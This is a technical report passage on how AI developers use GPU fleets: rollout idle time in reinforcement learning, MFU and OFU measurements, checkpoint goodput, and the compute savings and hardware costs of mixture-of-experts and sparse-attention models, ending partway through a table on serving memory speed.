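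After pretraining, developers improve a model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to practice tasks, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers, a stage called rollout, takes most of the time in each step, 50–76% in *TAILROLL* (2026) and 60–80% in *BatchGen* (2026).

Like any decoding, rollout is limited by memory speed and makes poor use of the arithmetic units. The answers also vary widely in length. In Beam's training, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, but 2% took more than an hour. About one training step in five included a rollout of more than six hours.

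If the trainer waits for every answer, more and more chips sit idle as the shorter answers finish. In BatchGen's traces, eight or fewer answers were still running for 30–80% of the rollout time, at most one for every two GPUs. *DORA* (2026) notes that more computing power can't remove this tail of long answers. BatchGen spreads the last answers over the idle chips and uses FP8 for them, but this shortens rollouts by only 5–10%.

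*TAILROLL* finds that the chips that generate answers are idle for 17–57% of rollout time. *TIDE* (2026) also counts the time chips spend on batches too small to use them well, and puts the loss at 17–40% of all GPU-hours per step. Recovering all of that lost time would make training 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast.

Asynchronous training recovers much of the time lost waiting for unfinished answers. The system trains on whichever answers are ready while the chips continue generating the others. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a system that gives generation and training separate pools of GPUs. DeepSeek alternates the two stages on the same chips, interrupting unfinished answers to begin training once enough samples have accumulated. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company now uses asynchronous generation for nearly all its reinforcement learning.

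The drawback is that some answers come from older versions of the model. Beam's trainer used tokens that were on average five versions old. *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?* (2026) tested the effect in a related method, in which a seven-billion-parameter model learns from the scores a teacher model gives its answers. A staleness setting of four versions multiplied updates per hour by 1.62 without a notable loss of quality. A setting of eight gave no further gain because the trainer had become the bottleneck.

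MFU is of little use for judging a fleet that does reinforcement learning. *ThunderSync* (2026) defines it as the trainer's FLOP divided by the most FLOP the training GPUs could have done over the whole period, including time spent waiting. This leaves out the GPUs that generate answers. In Beam's reinforcement learning, about 80% of the resources went to generation, so MFU defined this way would cover only about a fifth of them.

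### The practical ceiling

For dense models on H100s, the best large BF16 benchmarks reach about 54% MFU. Nvidia reports that multiplication takes 70% of the time for Llama 3 405B. If the same share applies to these benchmarks, the multiplications run at about 54/0.70, or 77%, of the peak rate, and halving the time for everything else would raise MFU to 54/0.85, or about 64%. This is a rough estimate, because Nvidia doesn't say which chip or number format the 70% applies to.

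Newer chips may have a similar limit. In a brief test by Tao and colleagues, a B300 took 24.7 milliseconds for one very large BF16 multiplication with random weights. That is 1,423 TFLOP/s, or 63% of the peak, before the losses that a full training run adds.

An MFU of 50–55% is therefore a realistic target for a large dense model in BF16, and much more than 60% is unlikely. An owner who starts from Meta's 41% could train about 1.3 times as fast by matching Nvidia's benchmark.

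For large MoE models trained in BF16 on H100s, the best figure here is 32% of peak, or about 30% after allowing for uneven expert loads. An owner whose runs reach only 20% could train up to 50% faster, but the gain depends on the model. GPT-OSS stays far below 30% even when Nvidia trains it.

Some of the difference between owners comes from the network, and software can't fully make up for it. Patel and Nishball report that one of Google Cloud's older H100 offerings had an MFU 10% below average on dense models of about 70 billion parameters, and 15–20% below average on a mixture-of-experts model.

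## Idle and wasted hours across a fleet

The MFU of a training run covers only the chips working on that run, and only while it is making progress. A fleet also has chips without a job, chips on small experiments and chips waiting for a crashed run to restart. Suppose an owner has 1,000 H100s. A large run uses 600 of them at 40% MFU and makes progress 85% of the time. Researchers use 250 for experiments at 15% MFU, and 150 have no job. The fleet then delivers 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.25 × 0.15, or about 24%, of its peak rate.

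### Where the hours go

Chips can sit idle even when jobs are waiting for them. For example, a job that needs 64 closely connected chips can't use 64 idle chips in 40 different places. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study of Alibaba's production clusters in which many GPUs were idle in total, but they were scattered across machines. Some had no free CPUs to work with, some were in the wrong part of the network for the waiting jobs, and others were reserved by users.

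Chips that have a job are often idle too. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), Lei, Fernandez and colleagues recorded the activity of 756 GPUs in an academic cluster every second for 31 days. In jobs of at least two hours, the GPUs were active 61% of the time. For 24% of the time they had no program loaded, for example because the job was still downloading a model. The remaining 15% consisted of pauses of five seconds or more in which a program was loaded but did almost nothing. Nearly half of these pauses came after a transfer over the link between the GPU and its server.

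Chips that serve AI models sit idle some of the time because requests come in bursts and the owner needs enough chips for the busiest hour. Lei and colleagues replayed request patterns from OpenAI, Qwen and Microsoft's Azure on their own GPUs. Between 7% and 65% of the energy went to chips that had a model loaded but no work to do. The replays used one 13-billion-parameter model and a fixed number of chips, so an operator who reassigns chips as demand changes should waste less.

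Training may be the harder workload for AI developers to keep steady. According to The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, GPU use surges when researchers launch runs and drops while they study the results and decide what to try next.

### Nvidia's study of its own clusters

*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed look at a large company's fleet. Across a collection of Nvidia's large internal clusters, training MFU averaged about 20% over two weeks, below the 35–50% the researchers consider healthy.

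Only about a fifth of the workloads reported model FLOPs utilization (MFU), so nobody knew how efficiently the rest of the fleet was running. Some of the reported figures were wrong. A mixture-of-experts job on 288 GPUs reported 54.27%, which made it look like one of the most efficient in the fleet, but hardware counters showed 25.58%. The model compresses each token from 2,048 numbers to 512 before the experts process it, and the training software had counted the experts' work as if they received all 2,048. With the correct formula, the job's MFU was 18.45%.

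Pedersen and colleagues therefore propose a measure that needs no knowledge of the model, which they call overall FLOP utilization (OFU):

OFU = share of clock cycles in which the matrix units are active × clock speed / maximum clock speed

If an H100's matrix units are active in 40% of cycles and the chip runs at 80% of its maximum clock, OFU is 32%. Nvidia's chips already record both quantities, so an operator can monitor every job without changing training code. The formula works for any number format because it is based on busy cycles rather than operations.

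Pedersen and colleagues checked OFU against reported MFU in 608 training jobs, which used between 8 and 5,888 H100s. OFU averaged 25.0% and MFU 25.1%, but the two measures agreed less well on individual jobs, with a correlation of 0.53. Leaving out 82 jobs whose operations the software had miscounted raised the correlation to 0.78, but the two figures still differed by more than ten percentage points in a sixth of the remaining jobs. OFU is therefore accurate enough to find jobs that need attention, though not to rank jobs of similar efficiency.

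OFU also counts operations that a program repeats to save memory. For a video model on 256 GB200s, OFU was 34% and reported MFU was 26%, and repeated operations explained nearly all of the gap. MFU excludes those operations by definition, although Pedersen and colleagues treat the 26% as a miscount.

A team training a robotics model on 256 H100s saw lower OFU than expected, so the team recorded what the program was doing. A debugging setting merged into the main code was making the GPUs wait for a slow check on the CPUs every time they exchanged data. Removing the setting raised OFU 2.5-fold.

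Raising Nvidia's average from 20% to 35% would yield 1.75 times as much training from the same chips. That may be unrealistic if many of the jobs train mixture-of-experts models, since Nvidia's best H100 benchmark for a large one reaches only 32% in BF16.

### Figures from other fleets

Other published figures range from about 10% to over 95%, largely because they measure different things. The Information's figure for xAI, which has around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, came from a person who had seen an internal memo. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026) uses data from 319 A100s at Princeton University, sampled ten times a second for ten days in autumn 2024. *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (Wongpanich, Oguntebi and colleagues, 2025) covers the TPUs that Google uses for its own work.

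| Fleet | What counts as use | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| xAI | Operations the model needs (MFU) | about 11% |
| Nvidia, jobs that report | Operations the model needs (MFU) | about 20% |
| Princeton | Processing units that have work | 29% |
| Lei and colleagues' cluster, long jobs | Time with more than minimal activity | 61% |
| Google | Time when a job has all its chips at once | above 95% |

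Looser definitions of utilization give higher figures. Google's 95% is compatible with low model FLOPs utilization (MFU), because a job can have all its chips and still use them inefficiently. Ordinary monitoring tools would have overstated utilization on Princeton's cluster, because they don't measure how much of each chip is busy.

A researcher at a rival company told The Information that xAI's 11% was appallingly low, but that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get above 40%. The Information doesn't specify whether xAI's figure includes chips that had no job. If it does, the figure for training runs alone may be considerably higher.

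Figures for ordinary businesses are lower still, but the evidence is weaker. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports average GPU utilization of 5%, based on data from Cast AI, which sells software for cutting cloud costs. The best organization in that data reached 49% on H200s and 30% on H100s. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 81% of the surveyed companies that run AI in production estimated that their GPUs sit idle at least half the time.

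### Failures, checkpoints and goodput

A large training run loses time to failures even when its chips always have work to do. All the chips work in step, so one failure stops the whole run. The program therefore regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the parameters and everything else it needs to continue. After a failure, it loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work it had done since then.

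Goodput measures what is left after these losses. *LayerCheck* (2026) gives the basic formula, under the name "effective training time ratio":

goodput = training time / (training time + checkpointing time + recovery time)

Google counts only progress that has reached a checkpoint, so work that a failure wipes out lowers goodput too. Suppose a run fails every M minutes on average, saves a checkpoint every T minutes, pauses for s minutes each time it saves, and needs R minutes to restart. Then

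lost share ≈ s/T + (R + T/2)/M

The T/2 appears because a failure comes, on average, halfway between two checkpoints. Saving more often increases the first term and reduces the second. The loss is smallest when T = √(2sM).

In the example below, the run fails every five hours (M = 300).

| | Checkpoint interval | Pause to save | Restart | Goodput |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 60 min | 1 min | 20 min | 82% |
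| Best interval | 24 min | 1 min | 20 min | 85% |
| Faster restart | 24 min | 1 min | 5 min | 90% |
| Saving in the background | 7 min | 5 sec | 5 min | 96% |

Together the changes give the owner about 17% more training from the same chips.

A run on several thousand GPUs could plausibly fail every five hours. *FFTrainer* (2025) gives a 91% chance that a cluster with tens of thousands of GPUs breaks down within three hours, counting only GPU failures. If failures are random, such a cluster would fail every 75 minutes on average, and a run on a quarter as many GPUs would fail about every five hours. In *What Comes Next*, the cloud company CoreWeave advertises goodput of up to 96% on Hopper chips and describes that figure as an upper bound.

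Restarting gets slower as runs grow. *FFTrainer* cites a case in which 2,048 GPUs needed 1,000 seconds just to reconnect to one another. Each server may also have to copy hundreds of gigabytes per GPU before training can resume. *PHOENIX* (2026) avoids a full restart by replacing the failed part of the system without ending the job. In a test on 64 servers, recovery took about 30 seconds, while the ordinary method took 150 seconds plus the time to repeat lost work. The model had only 2.3 billion parameters, so the test doesn't show how well the method works for the largest runs.

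Storage can also be the bottleneck. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a training run on 504 B200s in which checkpoint saves averaged only 16% of the storage system's maximum write speed. Tests on two to four servers had missed one storage problem that appeared only when about 60 servers were running together.

Reinforcement learning is less fragile because the chips that generate answers don't all have to work in step. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a system that used up to 8,576 GPUs for generation. If a group of them failed, it could recover by itself while the others kept running. Only a failure in the trainer or the control service forced the whole job to restart from a checkpoint.

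### Putting idle chips to work

A machine reserved for one researcher sits idle between that person's experiments. A shared pool with one queue can give those hours to someone else. Princeton already had such a pool, but the typical job that needed several GPUs still waited two days. The scheduler gives each job whole GPUs, and half of the single-GPU jobs kept fewer than 5% of the chip's processing units busy on average.

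Sheinberg and colleagues recommend running several small jobs on one chip. Three quarters of the single-GPU jobs used less than a fifth of the chip's processing units on average and never more than a fifth of its memory, so there is often room for others. Nvidia's chips can either run programs side by side or be split into fixed partitions, which isolate the jobs better but are less flexible. The main danger is that one job runs out of memory and disrupts the others. Better time estimates would also help, because only about a fifth of Princeton's jobs ran for close to the time their users requested. Software for sharing chips is also getting easier to obtain, since Nvidia made Run:ai, its platform for sharing GPUs among jobs, open source in October 2026.

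An owner can fill gaps with preemptible research jobs, which the scheduler may stop whenever something more urgent arrives. A stopped job loses the work since its last checkpoint. If a job saves every 30 minutes, takes 5 minutes to restart and is stopped once every eight hours, each stop loses an average of 15 minutes of work plus the restart time, or about 4% of the eight hours. That loss is small compared with leaving the chips idle. Google's scheduler tends to evict medium-sized jobs, because the largest take too long to restart and the smallest usually finish soon anyway.

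**Quiet serving hours.** When demand is low, serving chips can run jobs that don't need to finish within minutes, such as processing large batches of documents or generating answers for reinforcement learning. Suppose a service needs 1,000 chips for eight hours a day and 500 for the other sixteen. That leaves 8,000 chip-hours free each day, a third of the total. Loading a different model takes time, so short gaps are harder to use than a whole night.

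An owner that can't use all its capacity may let another company use the rest. xAI gave its competitor Anthropic use of its Colossus 1 cluster, which has over 220,000 accelerators. Tom's Hardware cites reports that the cluster may have had more capacity than users of xAI's Grok model needed.

**Unused power.** Data centres usually reserve enough electricity for every rack to draw its maximum at once, which rarely happens. The GPUs in Lei and colleagues' cluster used 42% of the energy they would have used at full rated power. Nvidia's *Maximizing AI Factory Performance per Watt with NVIDIA DSX MaxLPS* describes software that shifts unused power between racks. For serving on GB200s, Nvidia reports that it could cut the power reserved for each rack from 125 to 90 kilowatts without losing throughput, so the same supply could support 39% more racks. An owner who can't get new chips can't fill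 those extra racks. Spare power speeds up installed chips only if a power limit is slowing them down. It could also let an owner keep old H100s running next to newer machines.

### Idle capacity that owners keep on purpose

Some idle capacity is worth its cost. Google leaves some machines underused so that high-priority jobs can start quickly. Wongpanich and colleagues add that running hardware at its limits can cause overheating and more failures.

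Queueing theory explains why a completely full fleet is a bad target. For a single machine whose jobs arrive at random and vary widely in length,

average wait = average job length × u/(1 − u)

where u is the share of time the machine is busy. At 50% use, a job waits for one average job length. At 80% it waits for four, and at 95% for nineteen. A large shared pool has much shorter waits at the same level of use, because a job can take whichever machine becomes free first, but waits still climb steeply as the pool fills up. If researchers need the result of one experiment before they can design the next, the delay may cost a developer more than the idle chips.

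Keeping some chips idle as spares can also increase the total training a fleet does. In the goodput example, cutting the restart time from 20 minutes to 5 raised goodput from 85% to 90%. If that required keeping 2% of the chips idle, the fleet would still do almost 4% more training. Serving has a similar trade-off between efficiency and speed. When Lei and colleagues concentrated requests on fewer GPUs and left the others idle, they saved energy, but users waited substantially longer for answers.

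Low utilization alone therefore doesn't prove waste. The case for waste is strong at Princeton, where users waited for days while most of the cluster's processing units were idle. Businesses that hold on to idle cloud GPUs are harder to judge. TechRadar notes that long delivery times make hoarding sensible for each company, but that it also adds to the shortage and raises prices for everyone.

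## Sparse models

An owner can also get more out of each FLOP by training a sparse model, which skips part of the arithmetic a standard model performs. "Sparsity" covers three separate techniques.

| Technique | What it skips | Use in large training runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixture of experts (MoE) | Most of the model's parameters, with a different selection for each token | Standard among developers who describe their designs |
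| Sparse attention | Most of the earlier tokens | Some long-context models, including DeepSeek-V4 |
| 2:4 sparsity | Two of every four weights, the same ones for every token | No publicly known frontier run |

### Zeros that the chip can skip

In 2:4 sparsity, at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Suppose four weights are 0.9, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.7. The software sets the two smallest in magnitude to zero and stores only 0.9 and −0.7, with two bits each to mark their positions. The chip's matrix units use the positions to pick out the two matching inputs and skip the other two multiplications. Skipping half the multiplications doubles the peak rate, which is how Nvidia's data sheets reach figures such as 1,979 TFLOP/s in BF16 for an H100.

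Training gets only part of that gain. One of the three multiplications in each linear layer computes the weight gradients without using the weights, so zeros in the weights don't speed it up. The other two read the table of weights in different directions, so the zeros have to fit the pattern along both rows and columns to speed up both. If they do, and both run twice as fast, the three multiplications together take two thirds as long. When multiplication takes 70% of a training step, training runs 1.3 times as fast.

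In exchange, the model loses half the weights in those layers. A dense model with half as many parameters saves as much arithmetic in all three multiplications and needs no special pattern. A 2:4 model is therefore worthwhile only if it outperforms that smaller model. The technique is better suited to finished models, which run only the forward pass and whose weights are fixed.

### One token's path through an MoE layer

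An MoE skips far more arithmetic and keeps all its weights in use. DeepSeek-V3 stores 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them, or 5.5%, for any one token. In all but the first few layers, the token goes through these steps after attention:

1. The router, a small table of learned weights, compares the token's vector of numbers with each of 256 experts and gives every expert a score between 0 and 1.
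2. The program adds a small bias to each score and picks the eight experts with the highest totals. After every training step, it raises the bias of experts that received too few tokens and lowers the bias of those that received too many.
3. The chip sends a copy of the vector to the chips that hold the chosen experts. This is called dispatch.
4. Each of these chips gathers the tokens that have arrived for each of its experts and runs them through the expert, which is a small two-layer network.
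5. The results travel back to the token's own chip. This is called combine. The chip adds them up, weighting each by the router's score without the bias.
6. The chip adds the output of a shared expert, which processes every token, and passes the sum to the next layer.

In training, the backward pass repeats the exchange in the opposite direction. A token's eight experts may be spread across several servers. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), DeepSeek's H800 servers use NVLink internally and a 400-gigabit-per-second network to connect to each other. DeepSeek-V3 limits how many servers one token's experts can be in, which reduces traffic on the slower network between servers. *DeepSeek-V4* drops that limit and relies on a redesigned layout instead.

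### Efficiency leverage

The FLOP per token depend on the active parameters, so adding experts makes a model larger without adding arithmetic. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, measured how much this helps. They define efficiency leverage as

leverage = compute a dense model needs / compute an MoE needs for the same loss

The team, from the Chinese company Ant Group, trained more than 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters. In most comparisons, it held compute per token constant and changed one design feature at a time, with budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It set learning rates and batch sizes separately for each budget, because settings that suit a dense model can put an MoE at a disadvantage.

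Three variables account for most of the leverage:

- A, the activation ratio, is the share of experts that process a given token, counting shared experts.
- G, the granularity, is twice the width of the token's vector divided by the width of an expert. A higher G means narrower experts.
- C is the training budget in FLOP.

The fitted law is

leverage = (A + 0.016)^(1.23 − 0.076 log₁₀C − 0.117 log₂G + 0.017 (log₂G)²)

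The paper doesn't give the bases of the logarithms, but the ones used here reproduce its main prediction. With 3.1% of experts active, a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOP, the exponent is about −0.65 and the leverage is 0.047^−0.65, or 7.2. With 10% of experts active, the leverage would be about 4.

The lowest activation ratio in the experiments, 0.8%, gave the lowest loss at every budget. Granularity has a best value of about 12, and the best value drops if the router spreads tokens unevenly. The leverage also grows with the budget, by about 26% for every tenfold increase with 3.1% of experts active:

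| Training budget | Predicted leverage |
| --- | --- |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.5 |
| 10²¹ FLOP | 5.7 |
| 10²² FLOP | 7.2 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 11.5 |

Tian and colleagues fitted the law to designs with a leverage below 6, and it also predicted the higher values they had held back. They then tested it at a larger scale by training an MoE with 0.85 billion active parameters (17.5 billion in total) and a dense model with 6.1 billion on the same trillion tokens. The MoE used about a seventh of the compute, and the final losses were within about 0.01 of each other. The MoE averaged 45.5 on benchmarks and the dense model 44.0, though the MoE scored much lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0). These results are good evidence for a leverage of about 7 near 10²² FLOP.

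*Every Activation Boosted* gives a figure of 7 for the Ling 2.0 models, but the evidence for it is weaker. Each model activates eight of 256 experts plus a shared one, or 3.5%. Ling-flash-2.0, with 6.1 billion active parameters, matches or beats dense models of up to 40 billion, but other companies trained those models on different data. The Ling team chose eight active experts, down from twelve in the pilot model, partly to speed up training.

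Whether leverage keeps growing beyond 10²² FLOP is uncertain. Clark and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the advantage of MoE models fades with scale. Tian and colleagues attribute that result to training every model on the same amount of text, which left the MoE models undertrained. However, a newer scaling law, which Sarkar and colleagues fitted to 150 MoE runs, also implies a limit:

loss = e + a/N_tot^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ

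(The full version has a fifth term, which is small for large models.) N_tot is the number of stored parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and S is the sparsity, meaning the share of parameters that a given token doesn't use. More parameters and more text shrink the second and third terms but not the fourth, which is larger for sparser models. With a large enough budget, a denser model would therefore do better. This isn't strong evidence against Tian and colleagues, because the data don't determine c and λ separately from the other constants, and none of the 150 models was dense.

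### Why the sparsest model can lose on a real cluster

Leverage is measured in terms of FLOP, but an owner has a fixed number of chips for a fixed time. Sarkar and colleagues, at Amazon, built a framework called MOSAIC to find the best model for a given cluster. It combines their scaling law with a model of training speed. The speed model predicts MFU and memory use from measured times for multiplications and data transfers on B200s. MOSAIC then searches for the design, and the way of dividing it among the chips, with the lowest predicted loss.

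If the only limit is a budget in FLOP, the sparsest design is always best within the range of the data. For a budget of 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, for example, Sarkar and colleagues find that the best sparsity is the highest they allow, 98.5%. They then ask whether four servers with eight B200s each could finish that run in five days. At peak rate, the servers could do 3.1 × 10²² FLOP in that time, so the run needs an MFU of at least 10.6%. By MOSAIC's estimate, designs with a sparsity above 96% can't reach that MFU.

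If each design instead trains on as many tokens as it can process in the five days, the best design has an intermediate sparsity. Its predicted loss is 0.031 nats lower than the sparsest design's (a nat is the usual unit of loss). Under the same law, a run on 100 to 400 billion tokens would need roughly 40–55% more text to lower its loss by as much.

Greater sparsity adds to three of the costs that lower an MoE's MFU:

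Storing more experts leaves less memory for intermediate results, so the program recomputes more of them or processes fewer tokens at a time. Some designs don't fit in the available memory.

Spreading experts over more chips sends more tokens across the network. In tests on B200s, MFU rose as each layer's experts were spread over up to eight chips in one server, but fell when they were spread over sixteen chips in two servers.

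With more experts, each one gets fewer tokens per multiplication, so the matrices are smaller. If a chip processes 8,192 tokens at a time and each token goes to two of 96 experts, an expert gets about 171 tokens on average. With 384 experts, it gets about 43. Spreading the experts over more chips doesn't change these averages. Treating all this work as one large multiplication can overstate its efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

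MOSAIC predicts that on 512 B200s, the sparsest design takes 1.7 times as long per FLOP as the least sparse one. Designs with the narrowest experts take 2.66 times as long as those with the widest.

The acceptable slowdown from adding experts depends on how much they lower the loss. For 20 days of training on 256 B200s, MOSAIC chooses a model with 14.5 billion active parameters and 95.6% sparsity, trained on 1.42 trillion tokens. Under the scaling law, doubling that model's stored parameters while keeping the active ones constant would lower the loss by about 0.009, as much as training on 17% more tokens would. The extra parameters are therefore worthwhile only if they reduce MFU by less than about 15%.

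For larger clusters and longer runs, the best sparsity stays between about 91.5% and 96.3%. DeepSeek-V3 (94.5%) and Ling-1T (94.9%) are in that range, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (96.9%) is slightly above it.

MOSAIC's own tests support its general principle better than its exact numbers. Sarkar and colleagues trained four designs on B200s, using more than 200 billion tokens for each. The table gives MFU relative to the fastest design.

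| Design | Stored / active parameters | Sparsity | Predicted relative MFU | Measured relative MFU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 experts | 250 billion / 8.5 billion | 96.6% | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| 128 narrower experts | 126 billion / 5.6 billion | 95.6% | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 32 experts | 66 billion / 8.5 billion | 87.2% | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| 32 wider experts | 66 billion / 7.3 billion | 88.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

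For much of training, the design with narrower experts had the lowest loss for a given number of FLOP. When Sarkar and colleagues compared the runs by hardware time instead, the 250-billion-parameter model moved ahead much earlier. Comparing models by FLOP can lead an owner to choose the wrong one.

But the 250-billion-parameter model is also the sparsest of the four, so no real run shows a model doing worse because it was too sparse. The 0.031-nat figure is also a prediction. MOSAIC seems to overestimate how much sparsity lowers MFU. It predicted that going from 32 to 128 experts of the same width would cut MFU by 36%, but the measured drop was 8%. If it overestimates the drop for other designs too, the best sparsity is higher than its estimate.

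Better software might raise model FLOPs utilization (MFU) further. Sarkar and colleagues used a basic setup without DeepEP, which speeds up token exchange, and the design that MOSAIC selected for 256 B200s has a predicted MFU of only 12.4%. Ai2 reached 34% with a different mixture-of-experts model on B300s, which have about the same peak BF16 throughput.

Newer designs meant to save FLOP need the same check. *SMELT* (2026) describes an MoE that runs its middle layers twice and reaches the same loss with 6.8–18.0% less compute. The design uses narrower layers to keep FLOP per token constant and more experts to keep stored parameters constant. In one model, the width falls from 1,280 to 1,056 and the experts per layer rise from 192 to 288. Both changes make the matrix multiplications smaller, so some of the saving may be lost on real chips.

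*Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (Kilian, Mkrtchyan and colleagues, 2026) adds "null experts" that do nothing, so the router can use less computation on unimportant tokens. In models that process images and text, this lowered the loss for the same average compute, because many image tokens carry little information. Benchmark scores peaked when about half of the chosen experts were null, although the loss kept falling as that share rose further. Text has fewer low-information tokens, so a text-only model might gain less.

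### What this means for H100s

MOSAIC has no results for H100s, and Sarkar and colleagues warn that owners of other hardware need to run the search again. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which favours less sparse models, especially on small clusters. Training with the common AdamW optimizer takes about 16 bytes per stored parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a 32-bit copy of the weight and two running averages. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would therefore take 10.7 terabytes, filling 134 H100s before the program stored any intermediate results. A dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on eight. B200s, with 179 usable gigabytes each, could hold DeepSeek-V3 on 60 chips.

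Memory also affects where the experts go. Keeping each layer's experts within one server would mean dividing DeepSeek-V3's layers among at least 17 H100 servers, or eight B200 servers. Longer pipelines need more microbatches to stay busy, and in the tests on B200s, MFU dropped when there were fewer than about four per pipeline stage. The alternative is to spread each layer's experts over several servers, as Nvidia does on H100s, but this increases network traffic.

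Ling-1T, for example, has 76 MoE layers and represents each token as 8,192 numbers. Sending them to eight experts in BF16 and returning the results moves about 0.26 megabytes per layer, or roughly 40 megabytes per token over all layers in the forward and backward passes. If all of that traffic crossed a network of 400 gigabits per second per chip, it would take 0.8 milliseconds. An H100 running at 30% of its BF16 peak takes about 1.0 millisecond to do the token's arithmetic, so the exchange would nearly double the training time if it did not overlap with the arithmetic. Over NVLink, which is about ten times as fast, the exchange would take less than 0.1 milliseconds.

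For the same traffic, H100s spend a smaller share of their time waiting for the network than the B200s in Sarkar and colleagues' tests. Both have 400 gigabits per second of network bandwidth per chip, but the B200s' peak BF16 speed is 2.3 times as high. This favours sparser models on H100s. Owners of thousands of H100s have enough memory for a very sparse model, probably about as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained on 2,048 H800s. Owners of a few dozen have to store fewer experts.

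MoE models run at a lower MFU than dense models, so their leverage is smaller in chip-hours than in FLOP. At the speeds of DeepSeek-V3 and the dense Llama 3.1 405B in Nvidia's FP8 benchmarks on H100s, a leverage of 7 in FLOP becomes 7 × 368/784, or about 3.3, in chip-hours.

DeepSeek's actual training run gave a similar result. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts training at 180,000 H800-hours per trillion tokens. At Nvidia's benchmark speed, Llama 3.1 405B would need about 890,000 H100-hours for the same number of tokens, or five times as many, although it has eleven times as many active parameters. In DeepSeek's tests, DeepSeek-V3's base model beat Llama 3.1 405B's on most benchmarks. The two models trained on different data, so sparsity may not be the only reason for DeepSeek-V3's advantage.

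### Sparse attention

MoE layers do not change the amount of computation that attention needs. In standard attention, the model compares each token with every earlier token, so attention's computation per token grows with the length of the context, while the rest of the model's stays constant. The table shows attention's estimated share of the arithmetic for a model with Ling-1T's dimensions, averaged over all tokens in a text.

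| Length of text | Attention's share of FLOP | Largest possible saving from sparse attention |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 tokens | 5% | 1.05 times fewer FLOP |
| 65,536 tokens | 46% | 1.8 times fewer |
| 1,048,576 tokens | 93% | 14 times fewer |

*DeepSeek-V4* describes two kinds of attention layer, which the model uses together. Compressed Sparse Attention works in three steps:

1. It merges the stored entries of every few neighbouring tokens into one.
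2. A small scoring network, called the indexer, compares the current token with all the merged entries and selects the most relevant ones.
3. The token attends only to the selected entries, along with the most recent tokens in uncompressed form.

Heavily Compressed Attention merges many more tokens into each entry and then attends to all the entries. The selecting layers can pick out details from far back in the text, while the heavily compressed layers give a rough view of the whole. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 21 layers that select up to 512 entries and 20 that merge 128 tokens into one. With a million tokens of context, a token attends to at most 512 selected entries in a selecting layer and about 7,800 entries in a heavily compressed layer, compared with a million in standard attention. The indexer still scans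 all the merged entries, so some of the computation keeps growing with context length.

DeepSeek estimates that at a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the FLOP that its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, needs to generate one token, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash needs 10%. DeepSeek-V3.2 already used an indexer to select tokens, but didn't merge them first. The estimates count operations, weighted by precision, and aren't measured speeds.

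At short contexts, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs more computation than DeepSeek-V3.2 because it has more active parameters, 49 billion compared with 37 billion. Leaving out attention, it needs about 98 billion FLOP per token, a third more than DeepSeek-V3.2's 74 billion. At a million tokens, its total is only 27% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, so DeepSeek-V3.2 must need at least 98/0.27, or about 360 billion FLOP per token, and about 80% of that must come from attention. If the computation for attention grows in proportion to context length, DeepSeek-V4-Pro begins to need less computation than DeepSeek-V3.2 at no more than about 80,000 tokens.

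*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses only one type of compressed attention and lets several layers share the same merged entries and selections. Lengthening the context from 4,000 to a million tokens raises the FLOP per generated token by only a quarter. DeepSeek trained it with sparse attention from the start, on sequences of 64,000 tokens. At that length, attention would take a large share of the arithmetic without sparsity.

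Owners who train mostly on short texts gain little from sparse attention. In Beam's pretraining, removing attention's own operations completely would have saved only about 2% of the FLOP. Sparse attention is more useful in later training on long documents and in reinforcement learning with long agent tasks. Even there, the gain in speed may be smaller than the saving in FLOP, because the chip has to collect scattered entries from memory.

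## Serving models on older chips

Serving models more efficiently frees chips for training and other work. Suppose an owner uses 60% of its chips to answer requests and 40% for training and research. If new software lets each serving chip handle 1.5 times as many requests and demand stays the same, serving needs only 40% of the fleet. That leaves 60% for training and research, which is 50% more chips than before. The same software also speeds up reinforcement learning, because generating answers takes up most of the computing.

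### Why memory speed sets the pace

To generate one token, a chip reads every active parameter from memory and uses each for one multiplication and one addition. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* gives figures for GLM-5, an open mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters. At eight bits per parameter, each token requires reading about 42 gigabytes of active parameters. The table shows how long this reading takes on an eight-chip server, and how long the arithmetic would take at peak rate.

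| | Eight H200s | Eight B200s | B200 advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory speed | 38.4 TB/s | 64 TB/s | 1.7 |
| Reading 42 GB | 1.09 ms | 0.66 ms | 1.7 |
| Arithmetic for one token | 0.005 ms | 0.002 ms | 2.3 |

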